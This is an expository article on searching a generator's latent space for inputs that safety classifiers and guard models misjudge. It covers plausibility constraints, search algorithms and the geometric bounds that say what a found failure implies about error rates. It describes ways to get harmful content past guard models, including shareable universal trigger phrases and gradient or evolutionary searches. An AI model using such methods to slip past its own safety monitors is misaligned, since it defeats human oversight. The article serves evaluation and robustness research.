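# On-manifold adversarial inputs for safety classifiers, and whether they reveal realistic failures

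## Safety classifiers, data manifolds and adversarial inputs

A safety classifier is a model that scores a text, image or scene for harm. The operator of a chatbot or image service sets a threshold, and the classifier blocks or flags whatever scores above it. A classifier that screens a language model's traffic is also called a guard model. Developers measure safety classifiers on collections of labelled examples, but they also search for mistakes, sometimes using a second model that has learned to produce realistic images or text. A program searches the second model's possible outputs until it finds one that the classifier gets wrong. This output looks like something a real user might send, but it is harder to establish whether real users send such things, and how often.

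### Scores, thresholds and errors

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from the AI company Reflection. The model takes a user's request, with or without the assistant's reply, and returns 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in the company's policy. By default, it flags an item when any of these numbers reaches 0.5. Guard models of the Llama Guard type instead output the word "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026), a case study in adapting guard models to local language use, takes the probability of that first word as the score. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that reasons from a written policy to a decision, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the model.

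A classifier makes a false negative when it passes a harmful item and a false positive when it flags a harmless one. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of "How can I not bomb the test at school?", a question about exams that a guard model may flag if it reacts to the word "bomb" and misses the context.

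At a threshold that flags 5% of safe requests, Reflection's classifier catches 78.6% of harmful ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, it catches about 79 of them and misses 21, while also flagging 495 of the 9,900 safe requests. Roughly one in seven of the 574 flagged requests is therefore harmful. A higher threshold would leave reviewers fewer requests to check but let more harmful ones through.

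The arithmetic holds only if the 10,000 requests resemble those on which Ovalle and colleagues measured the two rates, and they warn that false-positive rates in production may differ. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), for example, thresholds that flagged 1% of one set of benign chats flagged between 2.0 and 3.6% of another. An error rate therefore depends on the inputs as well as the classifier, and is hard to interpret unless the population of inputs is specified. The deployment distribution is the population of inputs a system receives in use, including those from attackers. A test draws its inputs from a different population, called the reference distribution, which may be a benchmark or the output of a generative model. The failure rate is the probability of an error under whichever of the two distributions is specified.

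### Crafted noise and natural errors

An adversarial input is one constructed to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and computed the smallest change to the pixel values that would make the network assign a different label. The altered pictures looked the same to a person. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a much faster method, called the fast gradient sign method. It works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that raises it. From 2017, some researchers turned to more natural errors. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017)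 objected that a deployed classifier is unlikely to face such altered images, and searched for adversarial examples in the output of a generative model instead.

Older research on perturbing images continues alongside the newer work. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats tiny changes to images as an open theoretical question, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) perturbs harmless pictures so that an image guard model flags them as unsafe.

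The objection about realism appeared in part in the early papers. Szegedy and colleagues described their examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the networks to a Potemkin village because they work well on naturally occurring data but fail at points that are improbable under the data distribution. Researchers usually use the idea of a data manifold to describe which inputs count as naturally occurring.

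### The data manifold and its stand-in

Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) illustrate the data manifold with a thought experiment in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. If you choose every pixel of an image at random, the result will practically never look like a photograph, however many times you try, because photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids. Yet you can always deform a photograph slightly and still have a photograph. The data manifold is this thin, smooth region where real data lie.

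The region also has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the number of dimensions from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. An image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 150,528 pixel values, but their estimates ranged from 26 to 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they used. To check the method, they generated artificial dog pictures in which only ten underlying numbers could vary, and the estimates settled at around ten.

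No one can inspect the manifold directly, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the manifold hypothesis is controversial. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) calls the low dimension an "empirical and conjectural premise" and places real images near a manifold, not exactly on one. The hypothesis fits text less well than images. According to *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), statistical tests have rejected it for the raw vectors a language model uses for single tokens (words or pieces of words), although the vectors the model computes from whole contexts do look low-dimensional. For text, then, "on the manifold" is often closer to a loose way of saying "reads like something a person would write".

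In practice, researchers use a generative model, or generator, as a stand-in for the manifold. It is trained on real items and produces new ones that resemble them. Many generators start from a short list of numbers, called a point in the latent space, and use a decoder to turn that point into an image or a sentence. Some systems add an encoder, which finds the latent point for a given item. The generator that Zhao and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had a latent space of 64 numbers. Changing those numbers slightly alters the slant or thickness of a stroke, whereas changing the pixels slightly mostly adds specks.

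An on-manifold adversarial input is one that a search finds on or near the data manifold and that the classifier gets wrong, although its true label has not changed. An off-manifold adversarial input is also misclassified, but real data would almost never contain it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) defines the on-manifold case formally. Let x be an input with true label y, x′ an altered version of it, f the classifier, and p the true distribution of the data. Then x′ qualifies if f(x′) ≠ y while p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′. This means that the classifier gives the wrong label even though the original label is still the most probable one.

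The condition on the label is hard to enforce because nobody has access to p. A search along the manifold from a handwritten 5 will eventually reach a 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" is correct. Zhao and colleagues ran a search on photographs of churches and towers, and one of the changes that moved a classifier from "church" to "tower" turned a tree into a tower, so the classifier may have been right. The problem is more acute for safety classifiers, because a search for harmful images that the classifier passes can drift towards images that are no longer harmful.

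### A digit and a film review

Zhao and colleagues compare the two kinds of failure using one handwritten digit and a small neural network that classifies digits. The fast gradient sign method covers the digit with a faint, random-looking pattern, and the network classifies it as a "2". Their own search leaves the background clean but thickens the bottom stroke slightly and thins the one above. The network again classifies the digit as a "2", but somebody could have written this version with a different pen. In a pilot study on 20 digits, with a different network, people found the generator's changes more natural than the noise 78% of the time.

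In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They searched over individual tokens for three words that would mislead it when placed in front of any positive review, and found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Later work on language models uses a closely related method, the token-level suffix attack, which adds tokens to the end of a prompt. The added text is usually gibberish too.

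Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, attacked a similar review classifier by searching the latent space of a text generator. With one phrase they found, "combined energy efficiency", placed in front, the classifier got only 19.96% of negative reviews right. They kept the search within a fixed distance of its starting point in the space of the generator's input numbers. This is a plausibility constraint, a condition that keeps the search among inputs that could occur. Other plausibility constraints set a minimum probability density or check that the meaning has not changed.

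A common measure for such text is perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text poorly. To calculate it, one takes the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and takes the exponential. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Song and colleagues used the average negative logarithm from GPT-2, without taking the exponential, and their phrases scored much closer to ordinary reviews than the gibberish did.

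However, an input can have low perplexity and still be unrealistic. In a second experiment, on pairs of sentences, the new attack phrases had even lower perplexity under GPT-2 than the genuine text. Yet human judges called genuine text natural in 83% of cases, the new attack text in 44% and the older gibberish attacks in 23%. "Combined energy efficiency" is a good phrase, but people do not open film reviews with it, so it is closer to the manifold than "zoning tapping fiennes" but still some distance from it.

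### Existence, plausibility and frequency

A search through a generator may find a harmful image that a safety classifier passes. What the operator learns from it about the system in use depends on which of three claims the image is supposed to support. Writing on the subject often confuses these claims.

One correctly labelled example is enough to show that a classifier can fail, but this is a weak claim because any classifier with less than perfect accuracy fails somewhere. One of the search procedures used by Zhao and colleagues samples points around an image's latent position and widens the range until a sample changes the classifier's answer, so it eventually finds an error for any classifier. It found errors for a digit classifier that was right on 98.71% of test images. The share of searches that succeed is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate. The distance at which the search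 finds an error does vary between classifiers, and in their experiments it was greater for the more accurate ones.

A failing input is plausible if it could turn up in real data. Plausibility comes in degrees, which can be estimated from a generator's density, a perplexity score or the ratings of a panel of people. These estimates can disagree, as the film reviews show. A generator also reflects only the data it was trained on, so a digit that is plausible according to the generator may be rare on the forms that a particular office scans, and the office may receive handwriting that the generator never produces.

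A failure is frequent if it has a high probability under the deployment distribution, and one example cannot show this, however natural it looks. Almost any photograph or long sentence is unique, so the classifier is very unlikely to see that exact input again, even if the input is ordinary. The frequency of the failure depends on how many similar inputs the classifier also gets wrong and how much of the real traffic they make up.

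Even a low failure rate matters when a system handles many queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations of language models typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If each query independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of finding a failure, while a million queries in deployment would produce about ten on average. Jones and colleagues distinguish this effect of scale from distribution shift, where the deployed system receives a different and more dangerous kind of query, but either can make a clean test result misleading.

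Implausible inputs can also be common. "Zoning tapping fiennes" would almost never occur in an honest film review. But Wallace and colleagues point out that attackers can share a phrase that works on any input, and people can then use it without access to the model or knowledge of how the attack works. Once enough people paste it in, it is part of the deployment distribution, and its frequency depends on what attackers choose to do.

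## How a search through a generator's latent space works

The thickened digit and the phrase "combined energy efficiency" both came from a search over the numbers that a generator takes as input. Searches of this kind have the same structure whether the target reads digits or scores text for harm. Let z be a point in the latent space, G(z) the image or text that the generator makes from it, f the classifier, and y the true label of the item the search starts from. A loss L measures how far the classifier's answer is from y. The search tries to solve this problem:

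maximise L(f(G(z)), y) over z, such that z meets a plausibility constraint and the true label of G(z) is still y.

If a safety classifier gives a harmful item the score s, the usual loss is −log s, so maximising the loss lowers the score. The search has found a false negative once the score drops below the threshold, provided the item is still harmful. A search for false positives starts from a harmless item and raises the score.

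The loss is easy to compute, since it takes one run of the generator and one of the classifier. The two conditions are much harder to check, so each method uses a computable substitute, and its findings depend heavily on that substitute.

### The search loop

Many searches begin with a real item x whose label is known. An encoder E maps x to a latent point z₀ = E(x), and the generator G decodes z₀ into an approximate copy of x. If the classifier gets this copy wrong, the generator may be at fault. Otherwise the program moves z away from z₀, decodes the new point, runs the classifier and uses the score to choose the next move. It continues until it finds a failure or reaches a preset limit. At some stage a person or another program has to check whether the label still fits the decoded item. If the generator has no encoder, the search can start from a random latent point and a requested class.

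*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete version of this loop for image classifiers. The program makes 25 slightly altered copies of the starting latent vector and decodes them all. For each image, it takes the classifier's confidence in the expected class and subtracts the highest confidence in any other class. If any result is negative, the classifier has made an error and the program stops. Otherwise, it keeps the ten vectors with the lowest results, splices pairs of them together at a random point, adds Gaussian noise and begins another round, for up to 250 rounds. The noise doubles whenever a round brings no improvement.

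The program doesn't check whether an image still matches its original label, so Maryam and colleagues showed each resulting image to two people. In one test the target was a classifier of handwritten digits, and the generator was a version of the image model Stable Diffusion that they had adapted to such digits. With the larger of two step sizes, all 87 searches ended in an image that the classifier got wrong. Both assessors recognised a digit in only 35 of these images, and only 12 still showed the digit the search had started from. A tester who skipped the human check would have reported 87 failures instead of 12. The same kind of generator did far better on photographs of pizza, where 63 of 73 images passed both checks.

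### An example in two dimensions

The effect of the plausibility constraint is easiest to see with an invented classifier and only two latent numbers. Suppose that a harmful item sits at the origin, z = (0, 0), and that the harm score at any point is

s(z) = sigmoid(2 + z₁ − 2z₂),

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The threshold is 0.5. At the origin the score is sigmoid(2), or 0.88, so the classifier correctly flags the item. To keep the example simple, suppose also that every point decodes to something harmful.

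The score falls fastest when z₁ goes down by one unit for every two units that z₂ goes up. A step of length r in this direction subtracts r√5, about 2.24r, from the expression in brackets. A tester who accepts only points within a radius of 0.5 from the start can therefore get the score no lower than 0.71, at about (−0.22, 0.45). This is still above the threshold, so the tester reports that no failure exists. Another tester accepts points within a radius of 1, reaches a score of 0.44 at about (−0.45, 0.89), and reports a false negative. Both tested the same classifier with the same generator and starting item, so their findings differ only because they chose different radii.

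The lowest score the search can reach also depends on the shape of the permitted region. If each coordinate may change by up to 0.7, the region is a square, and the score at one of its corners is 0.48. A disc of radius 0.7 contains no score below 0.61.

An evaluator can avoid choosing a radius in advance by reporting the smallest radius at which a failure appears, which here is 2/√5, or about 0.89. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) estimate this distance for image classifiers in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*. They search a large ball, find a failure, then restart with the radius reduced to the distance of that failure. The distance is more informative than a yes or no, but it can't be interpreted without looking at how much the decoded item has changed.

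The distance does not measure the failure rate either. If the generator draws z₁ and z₂ from a standard normal distribution, about 19% of its outputs score below 0.5, but fewer than 1% both score below 0.5 and come from points within 1 of the origin. Subset simulation, a method for estimating small probabilities, moves gradually towards low scores like a search, but it also estimates how probable each score level is.

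### Constraints on the search

The radius in the example sets the simplest plausibility constraint, a ball around the starting code. It rules out large changes, on the assumption that an item close to x in the latent space has the same label as x. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on this assumption and that it can fail for large changes. Stutz and colleagues allowed each of ten latent numbers to move by at most 0.3.

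The same radius can be too large for one item and too small for another. If x lies near the edge of its class, a step much shorter than the radius can carry it into another class, while for an item in the middle of its class, the ball may leave out much of the ordinary variation. If the encoder places z₀ badly, the search explores the neighbourhood of some other item.

Another constraint sets a minimum prior density for z. Generators usually learn to turn random numbers from a known distribution, the prior, into realistic items. The prior is often a standard normal distribution, in which each number is independent and has mean 0 and variance 1. This minimum keeps z out of regions that were rarely sampled in training, where the generator's output may be meaningless. Some methods approximate this by limiting each coordinate. Stutz and colleagues kept every latent number between −2 and 2, in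 addition to the ball constraint. Maryam and colleagues clipped each vector to the range of values seen while training the generator, and concluded from preliminary experiments that this was necessary for valid images. With clipping, they found no clear evidence that larger steps produced more invalid images or more label changes.

A related method, truncation, keeps latent codes near the centre of the space. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) compared two ways of searching this restricted space. One was random truncation, and the other mixed latent codes and used binary search to approach the classifier's decision boundary. On three small-image datasets, the mixing method found more faults and produced images that were more varied and more often valid.

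A density floor does not stop the search from changing the label, since a handwritten 6 is about as probable as a 5. A class-conditional generator addresses this more directly by taking the desired label as an extra input, so the search can hold the label fixed and vary only z. Song, Kushman and colleagues used such a generator against image classifiers in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), and replaced the strict conditions with penalties. Their loss rewards fooling the target classifier and penalises straying from a random starting point. A third term grows when a second classifier, trained together with the generator, no longer recognises the requested class.

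This constraint rules out label changes only to the extent that the generator produces the class requested. In one of Song and colleagues' tests on digits, people failed to see the requested digit in about one image in nine, and in more than four in ten when the requested digit was a 1. The second classifier can catch such cases if its mistakes differ from the target's, which they hypothesize. Harmful content also presents a further problem, because a generator conditioned on the label "harmful" learns whatever was labeled harmful in its training data, which may not match the policy the safety classifier is supposed to enforce.

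*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes a search that doesn't need an image's true label. It looks for two latent points that produce nearly identical images but very different classifier outputs. If the two images have the same true label, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. However, neither image has to resemble a real one. The limit on the distance between the two images must also allow for the gap between real images and the generator's closest copies, so a poor generator needs a looser limit. Jalal and colleagues warn that training a classifier against such a search may make it robust to images it will never receive and worse on real ones.

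For text, some methods allow only rewrites that keep the meaning. *REALISTA*, which searches for prompts that make language models give false answers, builds a set of such rewrites for each prompt and searches their combinations in latent space. *SECA* (2025) discards any candidate prompt that fails a check for equivalence or coherence. These constraints rule out gibberish and changes of subject. But a search limited to combinations of known rewrites misses any failure outside them, and a blend of two acceptable rewrites may not be acceptable. Filtering candidates also depends on the model that checks them, whose mistakes can let bad prompts through or discard good ones.

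### Density in many dimensions

Treating high density as a sign that an input is realistic does little harm in a two-dimensional latent space, but it can mislead in larger ones. Generators commonly have a hundred or more latent numbers, and with that many, a generator practically never draws the point of highest density.

The standard normal density at z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), where ‖z‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, so requiring a minimum density confines z to a ball around the origin. In d dimensions, the squared length of a random draw is the sum of d squares, each averaging 1, so the squared length is close to d and the length is close to √d. In 100 dimensions, nearly every draw has a length between 8 and 12. The density at the origin is about e⁵⁰ (5 × 10²¹) times the density at a distance of 10, but practically all draws fall near that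 distance because there is far more volume there. In two dimensions, the corresponding ratio of densities is only about 2.7.

Nearly all draws from a distribution fall in a region called the typical set. A model that assigns a density to each image can assign higher density to images from a different data set than to its own training data. To explain this, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that real inputs belong to the typical set but need not have high density. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), an algorithm that searched for images to which diffusion models assign very high density produced blurred pictures and unnatural cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons.

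A search with a density floor can drift towards bland or blurred items. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that shrinking the latent vector moved the image towards an "averaged" member of its class. An error on such an image reveals little about errors on ordinary images. A strict floor can also exclude most of what the generator normally produces. If each latent number must lie between −2 and 2, about 63% of random draws qualify in ten dimensions, but fewer than 1% do in 100.

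A better rule is to keep ‖z‖ close to √d. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes this kind of check as a typicality test. This check rejects the origin, but it accepts some vectors it should reject. In 100 dimensions, for example, the vector with 10 in the first position and 0 everywhere else has exactly the right length, even though a standard normal number will practically never be as large as 10. The paper also points out that a typical set is hard to define for more complicated distributions.

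Buzhinsky and colleagues change the latent vector z in a way that keeps its usual length. They add Gaussian noise of size ε to each latent number, which would make the vector too long, and then divide the result by √(1 + ε²) to correct for this. A random draw from the prior therefore remains a random draw from the prior, however large the noise is. This works as long as the direction of the change is random. In a search for failures, an optimiser sets the direction, so Buzhinsky and colleagues have to limit the length of the change instead.

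### Ways of moving z

The crudest optimiser, used by Zhao and colleagues, samples at random at increasing distances from the starting point and needs only the classifier's predictions. For images, they drew 5,000 samples per round and widened the range by 0.01 each time, so finding a failure at a distance of 1 would take 500,000 classifications. A variant that starts with a wide range and then narrows it ran about four times faster.

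Random sampling also makes failures look further away than they are. Suppose the two-dimensional example had 98 more latent numbers that did not affect the score. The nearest failure would still be 0.89 away, but a random step of length 1 would typically move only 0.1 in the direction that matters, because the rest of the step would go into dimensions with no effect. With 5,000 samples per round, the program would usually find its first failure more than 2 away from the start. The reported distance is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and the gap tends to grow with the number of dimensions.

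Gradient ascent avoids this waste, provided the tester has access to the weights of the classifier and the generator. The program works backwards from the loss, through the classifier to the pixels and then through the generator to z, to calculate which small change in z raises the loss fastest. It then makes that change. If this takes z outside the permitted region, the program moves it to the nearest permitted point and continues. In the example, the best direction is the same everywhere, so the search would go straight to the nearest failure and the 98 idle dimensions would make no difference.

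Real classifiers are less regular, so the search can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a failure exists elsewhere in the region. Stutz and colleagues therefore ran up to 40 steps from each of five random starting points, and Buzhinsky and colleagues also used restarts. Even with restarts, a gradient search that finds no failure doesn't prove that the region contains none. In the example, we can prove that the disc of radius 0.5 is safe, because the score has a simple formula.

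A tester who can see a classifier's scores but not its gradients can use a derivative-free search. The program of Maryam and colleagues does this through splicing and mutation, and *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) also applies evolutionary search to latent vectors. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) moves a starting item's latent vector in directions set by examples from other classes. Moving in these directions is a sensible way to find a classifier's boundary, but it is also likely to change the true label, so the accompanying check on how far the image has drifted is important.

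A more systematic option is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) applies it to the latent space of a model for engineering designs, and the procedure would be the same with a classifier's loss. The program draws a batch of points from a Gaussian cloud and ranks them by their loss. It then moves the cloud's centre towards the best points, stretches the cloud along the directions where good points tend to lie, and adjusts its overall size before drawing the next batch. In the two-dimensional example, the cloud would lengthen along the line from the origin to the nearest failure and move along it towards the failure.

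CMA-ES stores a number for every pair of dimensions to determine how to stretch the cloud. A search over 100 latent numbers needs a table of 10,000 entries, while the Stable Diffusion model that Maryam and colleagues used has 16,384 latent numbers and would need 268 million entries. *An evolutionary strategy for DeltaE* (2017) gives the method's typical range as three to a hundred dimensions. *GENSR* (2026), which searches a latent space of equations, reduces the computation by updating only the dimensions with the largest variance.

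All these methods except random sampling need the safety classifier's score. If the classifier returns only "blocked" or "allowed", every attempt before the first failure gets the same result, so CMA-ES cannot rank them. An operator testing its own classifier can read the scores, but an outsider often cannot.

### Why text is harder

An image decoder turns a small change in z into a small change in the picture, but text consists of discrete tokens with nothing in between. A typical text decoder scores every token in its vocabulary and outputs the one with the highest score. As z moves, the sentence stays the same until a different token scores highest, and then it changes abruptly. The output has no useful gradient, because small steps usually don't change it.

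The jumps are easy to trigger with a step in the right direction. Wang (2026), in *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?*, studied four text decoders while investigating fast text generation. A step towards the nearest point where a token would change altered 47% to 77% of tokens, whereas a random step of the same length altered almost none. Image decoders showed no comparable difference. Resistance to random noise is therefore weak evidence that the meaning will survive a search, because a search does not move in random directions.

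Distances in the latent space may also be a poor guide to how similar two sentences are. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) trained an encoder and decoder on artificial sequences from five distinct groups and found that the groups mixed together in the latent space. Training the model to restore corrupted sequences brought similar ones closer together. Without this or a similar measure, a ball around z₀ may contain sentences with little in common. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, "The man is walking his dog" became "A man is winning a race."

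Even a slight change to a request can invalidate a test of a safety classifier, because it can change the correct label. "How do I get into my neighbour's account?" and "How do I get into my own account?" differ by one word, but the first is probably harmful and the second is not. If the search turns the first into the second, a program that assumes the label is unchanged would count the classifier's correct pass as a false negative.

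*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent search that doesn't need a gradient through the decoder. The target is a model that marks the part of an image described by a query. An encoder turns the query into a vector, and the program samples vectors from a Gaussian centred on it, decodes them into new queries and measures how badly the target performs on each. It then shifts the Gaussian towards the samples that reduced performance most, with a penalty for moving its centre far from the original vector.

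The penalty does not guarantee a valid paraphrase, so Zinkovich and colleagues also tested whether a language model could check paraphrases. They labelled 310 pairs of original and altered queries by hand and compared their labels with the model's. With a plain instruction, Qwen3-32B accepted 96% of the valid paraphrases, but only 48% of everything it accepted was valid. It tended to accept long, riddle-like rewordings that hid what the user was asking for. A more detailed instruction, together with filters for punctuation and similarity, lowered the share of valid paraphrases it accepted to 85% but raised the valid share of everything it accepted to 67%. About a third of the failures in an automatically checked list could therefore come from queries whose meaning or form had changed.

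## What the mathematics implies about errors on the manifold

In a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, most starting points have an error fairly close by, even if the classifier is wrong about only one item in a million. This follows from the geometry of the normal distribution and applies to every classifier with a nonzero error rate. So if a search starts from a harmful image and soon reaches a similar one that the classifier passes, that does not necessarily mean the classifier is weak.

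### The isoperimetric argument

Suppose a generator turns a vector z of d independent standard normal numbers into an image. Let E be the set of vectors whose images the classifier gets wrong, and let p be the probability that a random z falls in E. Then p is the classifier's failure rate on images sampled from the generator.

Consider first a classifier that errs exactly when the first latent number, z₁, is below −4.75. A standard normal number falls that low about once in a million draws, so p is about 10⁻⁶. From any other point, the shortest path to an error lowers only z₁, so the distance is z₁ + 4.75. Since z₁ is negative half the time, half of all points lie within 4.75 units of an error, and nearly 98% lie within 6.75.

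This error set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell and Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s, shows that a half-space is the best case. Among all sets with the same probability, it has the fewest points near it, much as a ball has the smallest surface for its volume. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and E_r for all points within a distance r of E. Then

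P(E_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r).

For p = 10⁻⁶, Φ⁻¹(p) is about −4.75, so at r = 4.75 the right-hand side is Φ(0), or one half. At least half of all points therefore lie within 4.75 units of an error, whatever the shape of E. Errors are closer if E is not a half-space. For example, if the same one-in-a-million probability is split between very low and very high values of z₁, half of all points lie within 4.22 units of an error.

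Whether 4.75 is a short distance depends on the number of latent dimensions, which does not appear in the inequality. In 512 dimensions, a typical point has a norm of about 22.6 and two random points are about 32 apart, so a step of 4.75 is short. In two dimensions, the same step would be long, because only about one point in 80,000 would have a norm above 4.75.

| Failure rate p | At least half of points lie within | Share of typical norm in 512 dimensions |
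|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 16% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 21% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 27% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03 | 31% |

### What a nearby error implies

A tester should expect on-manifold errors near most starting points, even with a very accurate classifier. Reducing the failure rate from one in a million items to one in a trillion increases the guaranteed distance only from 4.75 to 7.03. At either failure rate, most starting points have an error within a radius of 8, although an optimiser may not find it.

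Safety classifiers fail far more often than this. At the threshold discussed earlier, Reflection's guard model misses 21.4% of harmful requests. If a generator with normally distributed latent variables reproduced the distribution of harmful requests exactly, at least half of them would lie within 0.79 units in latent space of a request the model misses.

A nearby error also does not set a useful lower bound on the failure rate. Suppose a classifier errs only when z₁ lies in a band around zero that is 10⁻¹² wide. Its failure rate is about 4 in 10 trillion, yet 68% of all points lie within one unit of the band. A search could find a very close error from nearly every starting point, even though random samples from the generator would practically never include one.

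If at least half of all points have no error within a distance r, the inequality implies that the failure rate p is at most Φ(−r). Showing this for r = 4.75 would put the failure rate at about one in a million or lower. But the tester would have to prove that there are no errors within that distance, not merely fail to find any.

An error can also be close to a typical point and still be unusual. In the half-space example, every error has a first latent number, z₁, below −4.75, which occurs once in a million draws from the generator. If z₁ controlled the brightness of a photograph, the search would have found an extremely dark one. Checking the latent vector's length would not catch this, because moving z₁ from 0 to −4.75 increases a typical length in 512 dimensions only from 22.6 to 23.1.

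### From latent distance to image distance

A short step in the latent space can produce a large change in the image. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, limit this change by assuming that the generator is smooth. In the simplest version, moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant. They also assume that the latent numbers are standard normal and that the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly.

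Their theorem concerns the distance to a changed prediction. Let r(x) be the smallest change to an image x that keeps it within the generator's output and makes the classifier give a different answer. If no class accounts for more than half of the images, then

P(r(x) ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For each class, the proof applies the isoperimetric inequality to the latent points of all the other classes. Those points together have probability at least one half, so expanding the set they form by a modest distance reaches most of the remaining class. At η = 2L, the formula gives 83%. If the images are scaled to have the same average norm as the latent vectors, about √d, a change of 2L is small whenever L is much smaller than √d.

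The result holds for any classifier, even a perfect one, because the new prediction may be correct, as when the change turns a 5 into a 6. Fawzi and colleagues infer from this that if small changes to an image never alter how people classify it, then no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images. They also note that their bound limits the size of a change but not how visible it is.

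*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adapts the argument to actual errors. It uses a class-conditional generator, so an image's neighbours in the latent space have the same true label by construction. If every class has an error rate of 5% and the permitted image change equals L, at least 26% of images are within that distance of a misclassified image. The smoothness condition need only hold for most latent points, and the bound is adjusted to account for the exceptions.

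Fawzi and colleagues show that if the generator only approximates the true distribution, the average distance to a changed prediction grows by no more than the generator's distance from that distribution. This average allows any change to an image, so the altered images may lie off the manifold. The paper also shows that off-manifold errors are easier to remedy in principle, by replacing each input with the closest image the generator can make and classifying that instead. The new classifier's prediction changes only if the input moves at least half the distance needed to change the original classifier's prediction on the manifold, but the on-manifold errors remain.

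Their experiments suggest that trained classifiers are much less robust than the geometry allows. On photographs of house numbers, with a generator of 100 latent numbers, the bound guaranteed that changes of at most 36% of the typical image norm could alter the prediction for a quarter of images. In three trained networks, changes of about 3% were enough. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the bound was 10% and the measured distances were between 0.5% and 0.8%. Distances in the latent space were closer to the bound. For the house numbers, they were around 0.06 units, compared with a bound of 0.16. Much of the gap in image distance may therefore come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness.

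How close points lie to an error or a different answer also depends on the shape of the error set or class boundary. Fawzi and colleagues consider a classifier whose answer alternates between unit cubes of the latent space, like a checkerboard. In 100 dimensions, by their formula, more than 99% of points are within 0.05 units of a point where the classifier gives a different answer. With a single flat boundary through the middle, the share is 4%.

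### Two concentric spheres

A tester rarely knows the manifold or the true labels exactly. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided both problems with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its original title, *Adversarial Spheres*. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a classifier has to decide which sphere a point belongs to.

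"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres. The network made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. A gradient search then looked for errors, rescaling the point after each step to return it to its sphere. This kept every point on the manifold and preserved its true label, which depends only on the radius. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

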